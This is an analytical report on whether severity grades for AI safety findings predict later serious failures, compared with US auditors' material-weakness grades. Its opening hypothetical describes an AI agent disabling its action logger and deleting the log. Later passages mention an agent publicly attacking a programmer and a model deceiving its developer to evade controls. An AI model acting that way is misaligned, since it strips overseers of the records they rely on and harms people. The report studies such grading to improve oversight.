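# Do severity grades on AI safety findings predict later serious failures?

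## What a severity grade is and what it would mean for one to predict

A severity grade is an ordered label, such as low, moderate or critical, that people use to record how serious they judge a problem to be. In AI safety, developers, regulators and the people who maintain incident databases grade both findings and incidents. A finding is a problem with an AI system or its safeguards that an evaluation, audit or monitor has recorded, whether or not harm followed. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is an event that nearly led to harm.

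Organisations use severity grades to decide which problem to fix first, whom to inform and whether to hold back a product. They assume that a high grade helps predict what happens later, but it may not. The people who assign grades often have an interest in keeping them low, and some problems are never graded. Testing this assumption requires a record of grades and a record of later serious failures, meaning the events the grades are supposed to predict. The tester has to define those events before looking at the grades.

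Suppose an evaluator tests an AI agent that writes and installs software. In 3 of 200 trial runs, the agent runs short of disk space, switches off the program that logs its actions, deletes the log and then finishes the task correctly. The trials run on an isolated machine and nobody is harmed. One grader calls the finding moderate because the behaviour is rare, has an obvious practical cause and could be blocked by changing one permission. A second grader calls it critical because every other safeguard relies on the log, and because at the same rate, 10,000 customer runs a day would mean 150 lost logs. Both graders have read the evidence correctly, but they disagree about what could follow. The best way to settle that would be to check what happened after the last few thousand findings with each grade.

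AI severity scales are too recent, and differ too much from one another, to supply a record of grades and later outcomes, but company accounting has one. Auditors in the United States have graded weaknesses in companies' financial controls under a federal statute since 2004, and researchers have compared the top grade with later events, including fraud (Donelson, Ege and McInnis). Medicine has checked severity grades against outcomes for much longer, but accounting is closer to AI because organisations in both fields grade flaws in their own safeguards and often have reason to grade them low.

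### The duty to grade

Financial controls are the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts correct, such as a rule that whoever approves a payment may not also record it. Until 2002, US companies had little duty to discuss these controls in public. According to *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (Ge and McVay, 2005), a company had to publish a significant control problem only when it reported a change of auditor, though banks faced stricter rules. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after Enron and WorldCom disguised their true performance and collapsed.

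Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, in force since August 2002, requires top executives to certify in their quarterly and annual filings that they have reported their conclusions about the company's controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a non-compliant report risks a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison. Section 404(a) requires managers to publish a yearly assessment of the controls over financial reporting, and Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to give an opinion too. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, requires managers to call the controls either effective or ineffective, and they may not call them effective if there is a material weakness, the most severe grade (SEC, 2016).

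The auditor's duty covers only larger companies. According to *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2022), a review by Audit Analytics, a firm that collects company filings, the first auditor opinions came with fiscal years ending on or after 15 November 2004, and the smallest companies began filing managers' assessments three years later. Congress later exempted those small companies permanently from the auditor requirement, section 404(b). Since 2020, an auditor's opinion has been compulsory for companies whose publicly held shares are worth at least $700 million, and for those above $75 million that also have $100 million in revenue. Newly listed companies can be exempt for up to five years.

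An adverse opinion is an auditor's public statement that a company's controls are ineffective because of a material weakness. Auditors issued 197 adverse opinions for fiscal 2021, 5.8% of the total. Among companies where only the managers reported, 38.4% declared their own controls ineffective. Company size explains much of the gap. Small companies often lack trained accountants, the problem that managers cited most in adverse reports. Ge and McVay had already found that companies disclosing material weaknesses were smaller, less profitable and more complex than others. A raw comparison of companies with and without the top grade therefore compares small, struggling firms with large, stable ones, so a researcher has to separate the grade's contribution from information already on the balance sheet.

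The auditor-graded group may soon shrink. In May 2026 the SEC proposed raising the main size threshold to $2 billion, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes to Overhaul the Public-Company Reporting Framework and Reform Registered Offerings*. An article on Mondaq reports the SEC's estimate that 80.8% of public companies would then be exempt from the auditor's opinion, up from 64.6% now.

### Three grades, one of them public

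The definitions come from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for auditors of listed companies. The PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007) is the standard now in force.

| Grade | Definition, in brief | Who learns of it from the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Control deficiency | The design or operation of a control does not let staff prevent or detect errors in the accounts in good time | Managers, in writing; the audit committee hears that they have been told |
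| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, yet important enough to merit the attention of those who oversee the company's reporting | The audit committee, in writing |
| Material weakness | A reasonable possibility that the company's controls will miss a material error in its accounts | Managers and the audit committee, in writing, and the public through an adverse opinion |

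The audit committee is the part of the board that oversees the accounts. An error is material, roughly, if it is large enough to matter to investors. A material weakness may be one deficiency or several combined.

The top grade depends on judgements of how likely the controls are to miss an error and how large that error could be. Ge and McVay reproduce a diagram that auditors use, with likelihood on one axis and size on the other, and material weaknesses in the corner where both are high enough. A high value on one axis cannot make up for a low value on the other, whereas it could in a calculation of expected loss. The corner therefore excludes both a near-certain error of trivial size and a ruinous error with only a remote chance of being missed.

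Neither judgement requires anything to have gone wrong yet. Suppose an auditor finds a $50,000 mistake in an account that handles $400 million a year, and traces it to a check that nobody performs. The mistake is negligible, but the missing check exposes the whole $400 million, and the auditor has to grade that exposure, which accountants call the "could factor". Munter, then the SEC's chief accountant, reminded graders in *The Importance of a Comprehensive Risk Assessment by Auditors and Management* (2023) that a company can have a material weakness without any material error in its accounts. He added that the could factor grows when the root cause lies in how the whole organisation assesses its risks. Researchers call such a flaw an entity-level weakness, as opposed to a flaw in one account or process. The second grader of the AI agent reasoned the same way, from three deleted logs to everything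 that depends on logging.

The same standard leaves room for argument about the grade. An auditor may lower it if another control would make up for the broken one and is precise enough to catch a material error. The PCAOB ties "reasonable possibility" to the older accounting terms "reasonably possible" and "probable", and lets auditors judge it without estimating a percentage. Because the auditor asserts only a possibility, no single grade can be proved wrong, even if a company with a material weakness goes on to have ten clean years. Only a record of many grades can show whether they predict anything.

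It is hard to test whether the middle grade, significant deficiency, predicts later failures. According to the SEC's *Definition of a Significant Deficiency* (2007), the PCAOB proposed in December 2006 to define the grade by its own test of likelihood and size. The final standard of 2007 left that test out. The remaining definition covers who should hear of the problem, and gives no probability or amount to check against later events. Outsiders also never see the grade. The SEC rule describes significant deficiencies as matters for the auditor and audit committee that "do not require disclosure to investors". Auditors pass on the problems below the top grade that they come across, but do not have to search for them. Anyone working from public filings can therefore compare companies that have a material weakness with all the others, but cannot tell whether significant deficiencies come before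 more failures than ordinary deficiencies do.

It is also unclear whether the top grade is a forecast. Formally, it describes the controls on the last day of the company's fiscal year, and every auditor's report must warn against projecting the verdict into future periods. Yet the definition concerns errors that the controls *will* miss, and investors read the grade for what it implies about next year's accounts. Treating it as a forecast therefore holds it to what its users assume, which is more than auditors promise.

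### Three measures and an invented table

An example with invented numbers can illustrate what it would mean for a severity grade to predict later failures. Graders called 200 of 1,000 AI findings critical and gave the other 800 a lower grade, and the later history of every finding is fully known.

| | Serious failure followed | No serious failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 192 | 200 |
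| Lower grade | 16 | 784 | 800 |
| Total | 24 | 976 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that later had a serious failure, here 24 of 1,000, or 2.4%. Sensitivity is the share of serious failures that had received the high grade beforehand, here 8 of 24, or one third. Positive predictive value is the share of high-graded cases that later had a serious failure, here 8 of 200, or 4%.

Of the 800 lower-graded findings, 16 (2%) led to failure, so critical findings carried twice the risk. An organisation with time to fix only 200 findings would do better to choose the critical ones than to pick at random. But 96 of every 100 critical grades were false alarms, and two thirds of the failures came from findings not graded critical. The table would therefore also support a manager who called the grades useless because of the false alarms, or a victim who called them useless because of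 the 16 missed failures.

The measures depend on one another:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × base rate ÷ share of cases graded high

With the figures above, ⅓ × 2.4% ÷ 20% gives the 4%. When failures are rare, the positive predictive value can be low even if the grading is perfect. If all 24 failures had been among the 200 critical findings, sensitivity would have been 100%, but the positive predictive value would still have been only 12%. To raise it further, the graders would have had to grade fewer findings critical. A low positive predictive value alone is therefore no evidence of bad grading. It is better to check whether sensitivity exceeds the share of cases graded high. If the graders had picked a fifth of the findings at random, they would have caught about a fifth of the failures, but they caught a third.

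Even that result could be due to chance. Grades assigned at random would put about five of the 24 failures in the critical group on average, and would put eight or more there a little under one time in ten. A thousand findings with complete histories, far more than most organisations could assemble, are not quite enough to establish that these grades beat chance. The small number of failures limits the test, which is why the size of the accounting record matters so much.

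### Repairs and revisions

The table assumes that graders assign a grade, leave it alone and wait. In practice people act on grades, and they sometimes change them.

A high grade often prompts a repair, which can prevent the failure the grader had in mind. Suppose the graders were far better than in the table, and 40 of the 200 critical findings would have led to serious failure if left alone, a rate of 20% against 2% for the rest. The developers fix the critical findings first and prevent 36 of the 40 failures. The remaining four are 2% of 200, so the recorded failure rate is now the same for critical findings as for the rest. An analyst who doesn't know about the repairs would conclude that the grades had no predictive value, even though the critical findings were ten times as likely as the others to lead to serious failure if left alone.

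US accounting has this repair effect in two forms. First, after a company discloses a material weakness, regulators press it to act. The law firm Troutman quotes SEC officials as saying that disclosure "is not enough without meaningful remediation". Successful repair then lowers the failure rate of companies with the top grade. Second, companies can repair flaws before they have to disclose them. Because the auditor's opinion concerns the last day of the fiscal year, managers who find a serious flaw in spring can replace the control. If the new control has run long enough for the auditor to test it, the auditor need not test the old one to give an opinion. A flaw that would have earned the top grade in April may therefore not affect the annual opinion. The companies that do receive adverse opinions are partly those that could not or did not repair in time, so the public grade depends on how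 quickly a company repairs a flaw as well as how severe the flaw is. This makes the top grade look more predictive if companies that are slow to repair are also more likely to fail.

The opposite error arises when graders revise a grade after the failure. Suppose reviewers of the original table, knowing about all 24 failures, look again at the 16 that followed lower-graded findings and decide that eight of those findings had been critical all along. The table would then show 208 critical findings with 16 failures (7.7%) and 792 lower-graded findings with eight (1.0%). Sensitivity would double to two thirds, and critical findings would appear to carry more than seven times the risk of lower-graded ones instead of twice, even though the revised grades gave nobody any extra warning.

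After-the-fact grading is a particular danger in accounting because the rules partly call for it. The PCAOB treats a restatement, in which a company corrects a material error in accounts it has already published, as an indicator of a material weakness. This makes sense for auditors, since an error that got through suggests a broken control, but it creates a problem for researchers because the failure can produce the grade. In a 2004 speech, an SEC staff member said that after a restatement, executives who had called their disclosure controls effective should explain why they still thought so or report that they had changed their minds. The effect can be large. The share of finance companies reporting ineffective controls rose from 9.5% in 2020 to 18.8% in 2021, which Audit Analytics attributes to regulatory guidance that set off a wave of restatements among shell companies formed to buy other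 firms.

It is harder to establish how common the practice is among ordinary companies, but regulators have suspected that it is widespread. The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Regulators Discuss Accounting and Auditing Developments at Annual AICPA Conference*, reports that Brian Croteau, then the SEC's deputy chief accountant, found it "surprisingly rare" in 2013 for managers to identify a material weakness when there was no material error. A year later he still doubted that companies were identifying material weaknesses properly. If most top grades are given after an error has already been discovered, a top grade is closer to a record of failure than to a warning.

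A fair test therefore counts only grades recorded before the grader knew of the failure. It also matters when the failure began. False accounts can go undiscovered for years, so an auditor may assign the top grade while a fraud is already under way. That grade predicts the discovery of the fraud, which would still be useful to investors but is different from predicting a fraud that nobody has yet begun. The same distinction applies when an AI model already has a dangerous flaw by the time an evaluator grades the first symptom.

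### What carries over to AI

Self-interest carries over to AI grades most directly. Under 404(a), managers grade their own controls, and under 404(b), the company pays the auditor who grades them. Munter warned in 2023 that some managers and auditors may unintentionally tend to judge each problem in isolation and explain away contrary evidence. An AI developer that grades a finding about its own model shortly before release faces similar pressure, usually with no outside auditor who is also accountable for the grade. Serious failures are also rare in AI, so we should expect even good grades to produce many false alarms, as in the invented table.

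AI safety offers fewer independent cases than auditing does. The percentages for fiscal 2021 imply about 3,400 auditor opinions and 6,700 managers' reports, whereas only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Each company may record hundreds of findings, but findings from one developer share the same staff, safeguards and grading habits, so they provide less evidence than the same number from separate firms.

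Accounting definitions have also been stable long enough to test. In 2004, the top grade required "more than a remote likelihood" of a material error. The PCAOB changed that to a "reasonable possibility" in 2007, the SEC's *Amendments to Rules Regarding Management’s Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* put a definition of the grade into federal rules that same year, and its core has not changed since. A researcher can pool more than fifteen years of grades and assume they mean roughly the same thing. AI developers replace their models within months, and a finding about one model may not apply to its successor.

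The yearly report may be the hardest feature to do without. Every company subject to section 404 has to file one, even if nothing is wrong, so researchers know how many companies received no top grade and can count the failures among them. With a database of voluntarily submitted AI incidents, researchers can count the critical incidents reported, but they cannot calculate the base rate they would need to tell whether serious failures are more likely after a critical grade.

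## How AI incidents and findings are graded, and whether graders agree

Some people who grade AI problems grade the harm an event did, while others grade the harm that could have followed, what a model is capable of, or the risk of a whole system in use. The agent that deleted its log in 3 of 200 trials harmed nobody, so it would get the lowest grade for harm done on any scale. Its grade for potential harm could be critical, as the second grader argued. A capability grade would depend on whether the agent can escape its monitoring when it tries to, and three clumsy deletions do not show whether it can. A system grade would depend on where customers use the agent. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a program that ranks job applicants is high-risk and a spam filter is minimal-risk, even if both run on the same model.

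Of the four, potential harm is closest to the top accounting grade, which an auditor can give before any error has occurred. A grade for harm done describes past events and does not require the grader to judge the risk of later failures. It may still predict them, since a company that has had one bad incident may be prone to more. Some scales mix actual and potential harm. On one scale in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, "severe" covers incidents that killed or gravely injured a small number of people and incidents that almost did, so a researcher who counts severe cases cannot tell deaths from near misses. Software vulnerability scores, OpenAI's levels for behaviour that its monitors flag, and Anthropic's risk designations for its models are further scales, and they do not convert into one another.

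### Legal thresholds for a serious case

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions that governments and international bodies use. The OECD's definitions, which are not binding, describe an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm and an AI incident as one that did. The OECD also defines two more severe levels, the serious incident and the disaster. A disaster disrupts a society through large-scale and possibly irreversible harm. The OECD sets no thresholds for deaths or financial losses to separate these levels.

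The EU AI Act has legal force. It calls an incident serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death makes an incident serious under the EU AI Act, but the Act gives no figure for how much damage of other kinds is serious. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents.

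A voluntary Code of Practice for these companies sets the deadlines. Companies that have signed it have two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They have ten days for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The deadlines are based more on urgency than on harm, so a disrupted power grid must be reported sooner than a death.

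California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The law lists four kinds. The theft of a model's weights and the loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or injury. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The fourth, the only one that requires no harm, is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same term and gives large developers 72 hours to report.

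Suppose an AI tool that sorts emergency patients overlooks one, who dies. The death is a serious incident under the EU definition. It is not a critical safety incident in California, because neither stolen model weights nor a loss of control caused it. A developer could therefore truthfully report several serious incidents in the EU and no critical ones in California. Each law also separates only the cases companies must report from those they need not, so a researcher who used legal reports as severity grades would have just two levels.

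### Five levels, with most cases at the bottom

The AI Incident Tracker, a project at MIT, grades more finely. Its scale runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and covers ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to damage to democratic norms (MIT, *Harm Taxonomy*). A language model summarises the reports of an incident and lists the harms. In a separate step, it rates each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings (Mylius, 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*). Mylius, who built the tool, does not claim that a 3 for privacy is as bad as a 3 for physical harm.

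The research group MIT FutureTech gave experts numerical thresholds for the same ten harms when it asked them to forecast AI risks. Three of the ten are below.

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
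| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people affected |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | A total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

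The steps on the scale are very large. One death and 99 deaths get the same grade, and a loss of $50 billion falls between two levels. The scale has to cover everything up to the end of civilisation, so ordinary incidents are bound to cluster in the lower levels.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the Tracker's data on 1,498 incidents from June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) were graded level 1 and only 10 were graded level 5. Those 10 grades are puzzling because, by the thresholds in the table, each incident would have cost at least $100 billion. Either the Tracker's own thresholds are lower or the language model graded some incidents far too high.

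Crowding limits how well even a perfect grader could predict serious failures. If 2.4% of the 1,498 incidents led to one, the base rate in the invented table earlier, there would be about 36. The ten incidents graded level 5 could include at most ten of those, a sensitivity of 28%. Counting level 3 and above as high would raise that limit, but a researcher should choose the cut-off before looking at the failures.

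Grades are even more concentrated for self-driving cars. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. Of these, 33 were graded negligible, 39 minor, three substantial and none severe, so 96% fell in the two lowest levels.

The researchers had no grade for physical harm in crashes, so they used a field that rates an incident's impact on national security. The 96% therefore does not show that the incidents were mild. Two well-known fatal crashes, one involving Tesla's Autopilot in 2016 and one involving an Uber test car in 2018, did not reach the severe level. The three substantial incidents were a navigation app's directions during a wildfire, allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian. Someone who read these grades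 as crash severity would rank the allegations against Tesla above a fatal crash. Abraham and colleagues point out this problem and recommend that future reports use an established crash-injury scale.

### Ten incidents put through eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues tried to turn broad definitions into a procedure that an official could follow under time pressure. They designed it only to decide whether an incident needs an international response. The official can escalate the incident, send an alert, or discard it.

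The procedure has eight criteria, which the assessor applies in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Is the system within the scope of the rules?
3. Has one of three emergencies occurred? These are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the uncontained theft of a dangerous model's weights, and a developer's inability to correct or shut down its system. Any of them leads to immediate escalation, even without harm.
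4. Does the incident belong to a pattern of related incidents? If so, the assessor grades the whole group.
5. Has the harm reached level 4 or 5 on the MIT scale in any category? If so, the incident escalates.
6. Is the harm spreading across borders in a way that needs a joint response?
7. Has the incident done permanent damage that affects other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that would have reached level 4, with a flaw that other systems may share? If so, the assessor sends an alert.

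The third criterion has a precedent in public health, where countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox, however mild it looks. The seventh requires a forecast, because it may take years to learn whether damage is permanent. Gomez and colleagues tell assessors to start with a worst-case estimate and revise it as evidence comes in. A test of whether such grades predict failures should use only the first estimate.

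The team then ran ten documented cases through the procedure.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Escalated (5) | State-backed hackers' use of Claude Code for espionage; sexualised deepfakes made with xAI's Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; that campaign's planting of false articles for AI models to train on |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an AI agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code |
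| Discarded (3) | An alleged ricin plot in India with no confirmed AI role; the Israeli military's AI targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The team graded the exposed database at level 2 or 3 for actual harm and level 4 or 5 for potential harm. Security researchers got into it in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, some of which could have let an intruder act through agents with financial permissions. The platform fixed the flaw within hours. The case met only the near-miss criterion.

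The team estimated the military case at level 5, the highest in the set, but discarded it because they treated military systems as out of scope. Their second criterion, as written, excludes no field of use. They discarded the school shooting because they did not regard the chatbot as a cause. OpenAI had flagged the user's violent conversations and closed the account, but the case did not meet its internal threshold for calling the police. The team discarded both cases under rules about what to count, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude that they were harmless.

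Gomez and colleagues draw on the test and a review of the laws to identify three design patterns that can hide serious cases. The first is to wait for confirmed harm. A developer can see that someone has stolen its model's weights, but it will rarely learn what the thief did with them, and under SB 53 the theft counts only once death or injury has followed. The second is to assess each incident separately. The third is to set thresholds in legal terms that nobody can test quickly. An engineer applying the EU clause on fundamental rights would need a list of every relevant obligation, a view of what would breach each one, and some sign in the company's own data that a breach had occurred.

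The test is good at finding such gaps but cannot establish how common they are. The team picked the ten cases to cover awkward types, graded the cases themselves and had no independent set of right answers. They also give two incompatible reasons for escalating the Grok deepfakes. In one passage, the combined harm crosses the severity threshold. In another, the deepfakes reach level 4 in no category and escalate only because the harm crossed borders.

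### Why many small harms stay below the top level

That inconsistency arises because it is hard to decide whether to grade a single image or all the images together. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Gomez and colleagues put a single image at level 2 or 3, and millions of images at level 4 or 5.

Suppose a criminal uses a voice-cloning program to take $5,000 from each of 300,000 people. Each theft is below $10,000, so it is level 1. Together the thefts total $1.5 billion, which is level 4. That total would also exceed California's $1 billion threshold if regulators counted all the calls as a single incident. Two careful graders could therefore agree on every fact and still differ by three levels if one graded a single call and the other graded the whole campaign.

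The scale also does not add together harms of different kinds. MIT FutureTech told its experts to use the highest level that applied, so an incident rated 3 for privacy, 3 for civil rights and 3 for malicious content is still a 3 overall. The scale does not account for who the victims are, either. Nearly a tenth of the Grok material that one group of investigators recovered depicted minors, and this did not raise the grade.

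A small harm can drop out of the grading process even earlier if its cause is unclear. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 people a week, roughly 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, show signs of problems such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. It is usually impossible to tell whether any one of them would have become ill without the chatbot. An investigator would have to compare rates of illness across many users, which someone grading a single report cannot do.

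Gomez and colleagues propose grading related incidents as a group. Incidents that share a technical cause, such as the same model, would count together if they occurred within about 30 days. The window would be 60 days for incidents that share a type of use or user, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models. EU rules for banks already combine related computer failures over six months. But a fixed window can split a slow campaign into separate groups. The Russian operation ran from 2024 to 2026, and under these rules any gap between incidents longer than the window would end the group.

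Grouping also works badly for continuous harm. Psychological harm from a chatbot used worldwide would always meet the sixth criterion, because it would always be spreading across borders, and officials would learn nothing new from an escalation. The team suggests watching for an abnormal rise instead, as banks do with fraud losses. Graders would also have to decide which incidents belong together before they know the total damage, or the group's high grade would come from hindsight.

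### How far two experts agreed

The examples so far involve people applying different rules. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research who applied the same rules, the instructions that the Tracker gives its language model. Working independently and without outside information, they read the reports of ten incidents and rated the severity of ten kinds of harm in each, which produced 100 pairs of ratings.

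The graders' weighted kappa was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is "fair" by a common rule of thumb. The graders agreed more when placing the ten incidents in the EU AI Act's four risk tiers, with a kappa of 0.56, or "moderate".

Weighted kappa compares the disagreement between two graders with the disagreement that chance would produce:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

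MIT used the version that squares the distance between ratings, so ratings of 1 and 2 count as one unit of disagreement, and ratings of 1 and 4 count as nine.

Kappa can be low even when graders agree on most cases. Suppose two graders each put 90 of 100 harms at level 1 and 10 at level 2. They agree on 84 harms at level 1 and 4 at level 2, and differ on the other 12. If they had assigned the same numbers of each grade at random, they would have differed on about 18. Kappa is therefore 1 − 12/18, or 0.33, although the graders agreed 88% of the time. Something similar may have happened at MIT, since most incidents do not cause most of the ten kinds of harm, and both reviewers would have rated many of those harms negligible. Such agreement would still be of little use to anyone who wanted warnings, because the graders in the example agreed on only 4 of the 16 harms that one or both of them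 put at level 2.

The 100 pairs of ratings come from only ten incidents and two reviewers, so they contain much less information than ratings of 100 separate incidents would. If one reviewer was stricter than the other, the resulting disagreement would look the same as disagreement caused by a vague scale. MIT chose the incidents to cover seven areas of risk and did not try to include enough grave cases to test the scale's upper levels. It calls the study a pilot and plans a larger one. The figure of 0.31 is therefore a poor estimate of how much graders agree in general, though it is good evidence that agreement cannot be assumed.

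MIT also tested eight language models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, along with GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5. The reviewers discussed their differences and settled on a consensus rating for each harm, which MIT then compared with the models' ratings. On severity, several models agreed with the consensus more closely than the reviewers had agreed with each other, which was 0.31. Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 exceeded that score by the most.

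The models did much worse on the EU's risk tiers. Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, GPT 5.2 and Gemma 3 27B all had negative kappas, which means they agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict, even though Gemma was among the best graders on another scale. Across all the models and instructions MIT tried, 43% of the wrong risk tiers were too high and 57% were too low. MIT then had Opus 4.6 suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on every classification in the study.

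The models may be less capable graders than their success suggests. A consensus reached by discussion is usually steadier than either reviewer's first answer, so a model can agree with the consensus more closely than the reviewers agreed with each other without being a better grader. MIT also developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents it used to score them, so they may help less with new cases. It plans to check this with a set of incidents it has held back.

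When MIT ran each model three times on the same incident, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time on average across the classifications. Haiku 4.5 did so only 69% of the time, despite its strong result on severity. Mylius's earlier spot checks of the Tracker suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating that differed from a human's by one or two points. These differences were more common for harms defined in words, such as damage to rights, than for those defined by numbers.

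### How disagreement hides prediction

Disagreement between graders makes a grade look less predictive than the judgement behind it. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the size of the effect in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the grade × reliability of the outcome)

Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, 1 means a perfect one, and a negative value means that one quantity tends to fall as the other rises. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of measurements that comes from real differences rather than measurement error.

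The formula follows from treating each recorded grade as the true severity plus a random error. The errors widen the spread of the grades, but because they are unrelated to later outcomes, they don't change the covariance between grades and outcomes. Correlation is that covariance divided by the standard deviation of each quantity, so a wider spread lowers it. With a reliability of 0.31, the recorded grades are spread about 1.8 times as widely as the true severities, which reduces the correlation to 56% of its true value.

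Suppose true severity has a correlation of 0.6 with later failure, which would make it a very useful warning. If the reliability of the grade is 0.31 and researchers measure the outcome perfectly, they would observe:

0.6 × √(0.31 × 1) ≈ 0.33

If severity has a correlation of 0.6 with outcomes, it accounts for 36% of the variation in them. The recorded grade, with a correlation of 0.33, accounts for only 11%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the relationship with the usual statistical test, a researcher would need about 20 cases for the stronger correlation and nearly 70 for the weaker one. These numbers assume an outcome measured on a continuous scale, such as money lost. If the outcome is whether a rare failure happens, the researcher would need many more cases. A weak or null result could therefore mean that severity does not predict failure, or that it does but the graders recorded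 it badly.

Using a kappa in this formula is a reasonable approximation, because Joseph Fleiss and Jacob Cohen showed in 1973 that kappa with squared distances is almost the same as a standard measure of reliability. MIT's small sample adds more uncertainty than this approximation does. A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.23 if the real reliability were 0.15, and as 0.42 if it were 0.5.

The assumption that later failures are measured perfectly is generous. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision, so Abraham and colleagues could check the AI Incident Database against official records. From 2019 to early 2025, the database had at most four self-driving incidents in any month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12. The counts differ partly because the database includes incidents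 outside California and depends on media reports, so 0.12 is not itself a measure of reliability. But a researcher who relied on news reports to count later failures would miss many of them. If later failures were measured with a reliability of 0.5, the true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.24.

Grading errors can also make the correlation look stronger than it is. Spearman's formula assumes that errors in the grade are unrelated to errors in the outcome. If the same language model grades both a finding and the later failure, a tendency such as rating everything about one company harshly will affect both grades. The two sets of grades would then correlate even if the first had no predictive value.

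Several graders are better than one as long as their mistakes are independent. By a related formula, averaging five graders who each have a reliability of 0.31 would raise the reliability to 0.69, and the true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.50. Averaging does not remove a mistake that all five share. If all five work for the developer and feel pressure to keep grades low before a release, they could agree almost perfectly and still give no warning of a serious failure.

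## Studies that follow graded companies forward to later fraud

US companies whose controls received the most severe grade from auditors in the mid-2000s were more likely than others to have a fraud come to light later, even though companies pay the auditors who grade them. The main evidence comes from a draft paper, *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2015). The researchers took auditors' opinions for the fiscal years 2004 to 2007 and checked whether a fraud emerged within three years of each. The detailed figures below come from that draft. The final version, published in the journal *Auditing* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2017), reached the same main conclusion.

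There were good reasons to expect no relationship between a company's grade and later fraud. Senior executives can override controls, so a company with excellent procedures may still publish false accounts. Auditors who find a weakness do extra checks, which may deter fraud. Executives who are falsifying accounts have a motive to fix visible flaws before the year-end grading. Rice and Weber had found that most companies that later corrected their accounts had failed to report existing weaknesses.

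### Counting only fraud revealed after the grade

The sample contained 14,093 company-years. A company-year is an auditor's opinion on one company for one year, so a company that stayed in the sample for all four years counts four times. Auditors reported at least one material weakness in 1,488 company-years, or 10.6%.

Donelson and colleagues identified fraud from legal cases that became public between January 2005 and December 2010. They used settled shareholder lawsuits over false accounts and enforcement actions by the SEC or the Department of Justice. Every case had to allege intent, which excluded honest mistakes. They found 87 lawsuits and 71 enforcement actions, which covered 127 frauds because 31 led to both. The chief executive or chief financial officer was among the accused in 115 of the 127, so the study is mostly about fraud involving top executives.

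A settlement does not prove fraud, but the main results held when the team left out the 56 cases that rested on a lawsuit alone. The team had no way to count undiscovered frauds, so it counted companies with undiscovered fraud as having none.

A fraud counted only if it became public at least seven days after the company filed the auditor's opinion. This rule excludes the many top grades that auditors gave only after learning of a fraud. Donelson and colleagues cite a finding that companies disclosed material weaknesses after 88% of restatements that involved fraud. *Material weakness disclosures and restatement announcements* cites a count by the advisory firm Glass Lewis in which 57% of the material weaknesses disclosed in 2005 came after a restatement.

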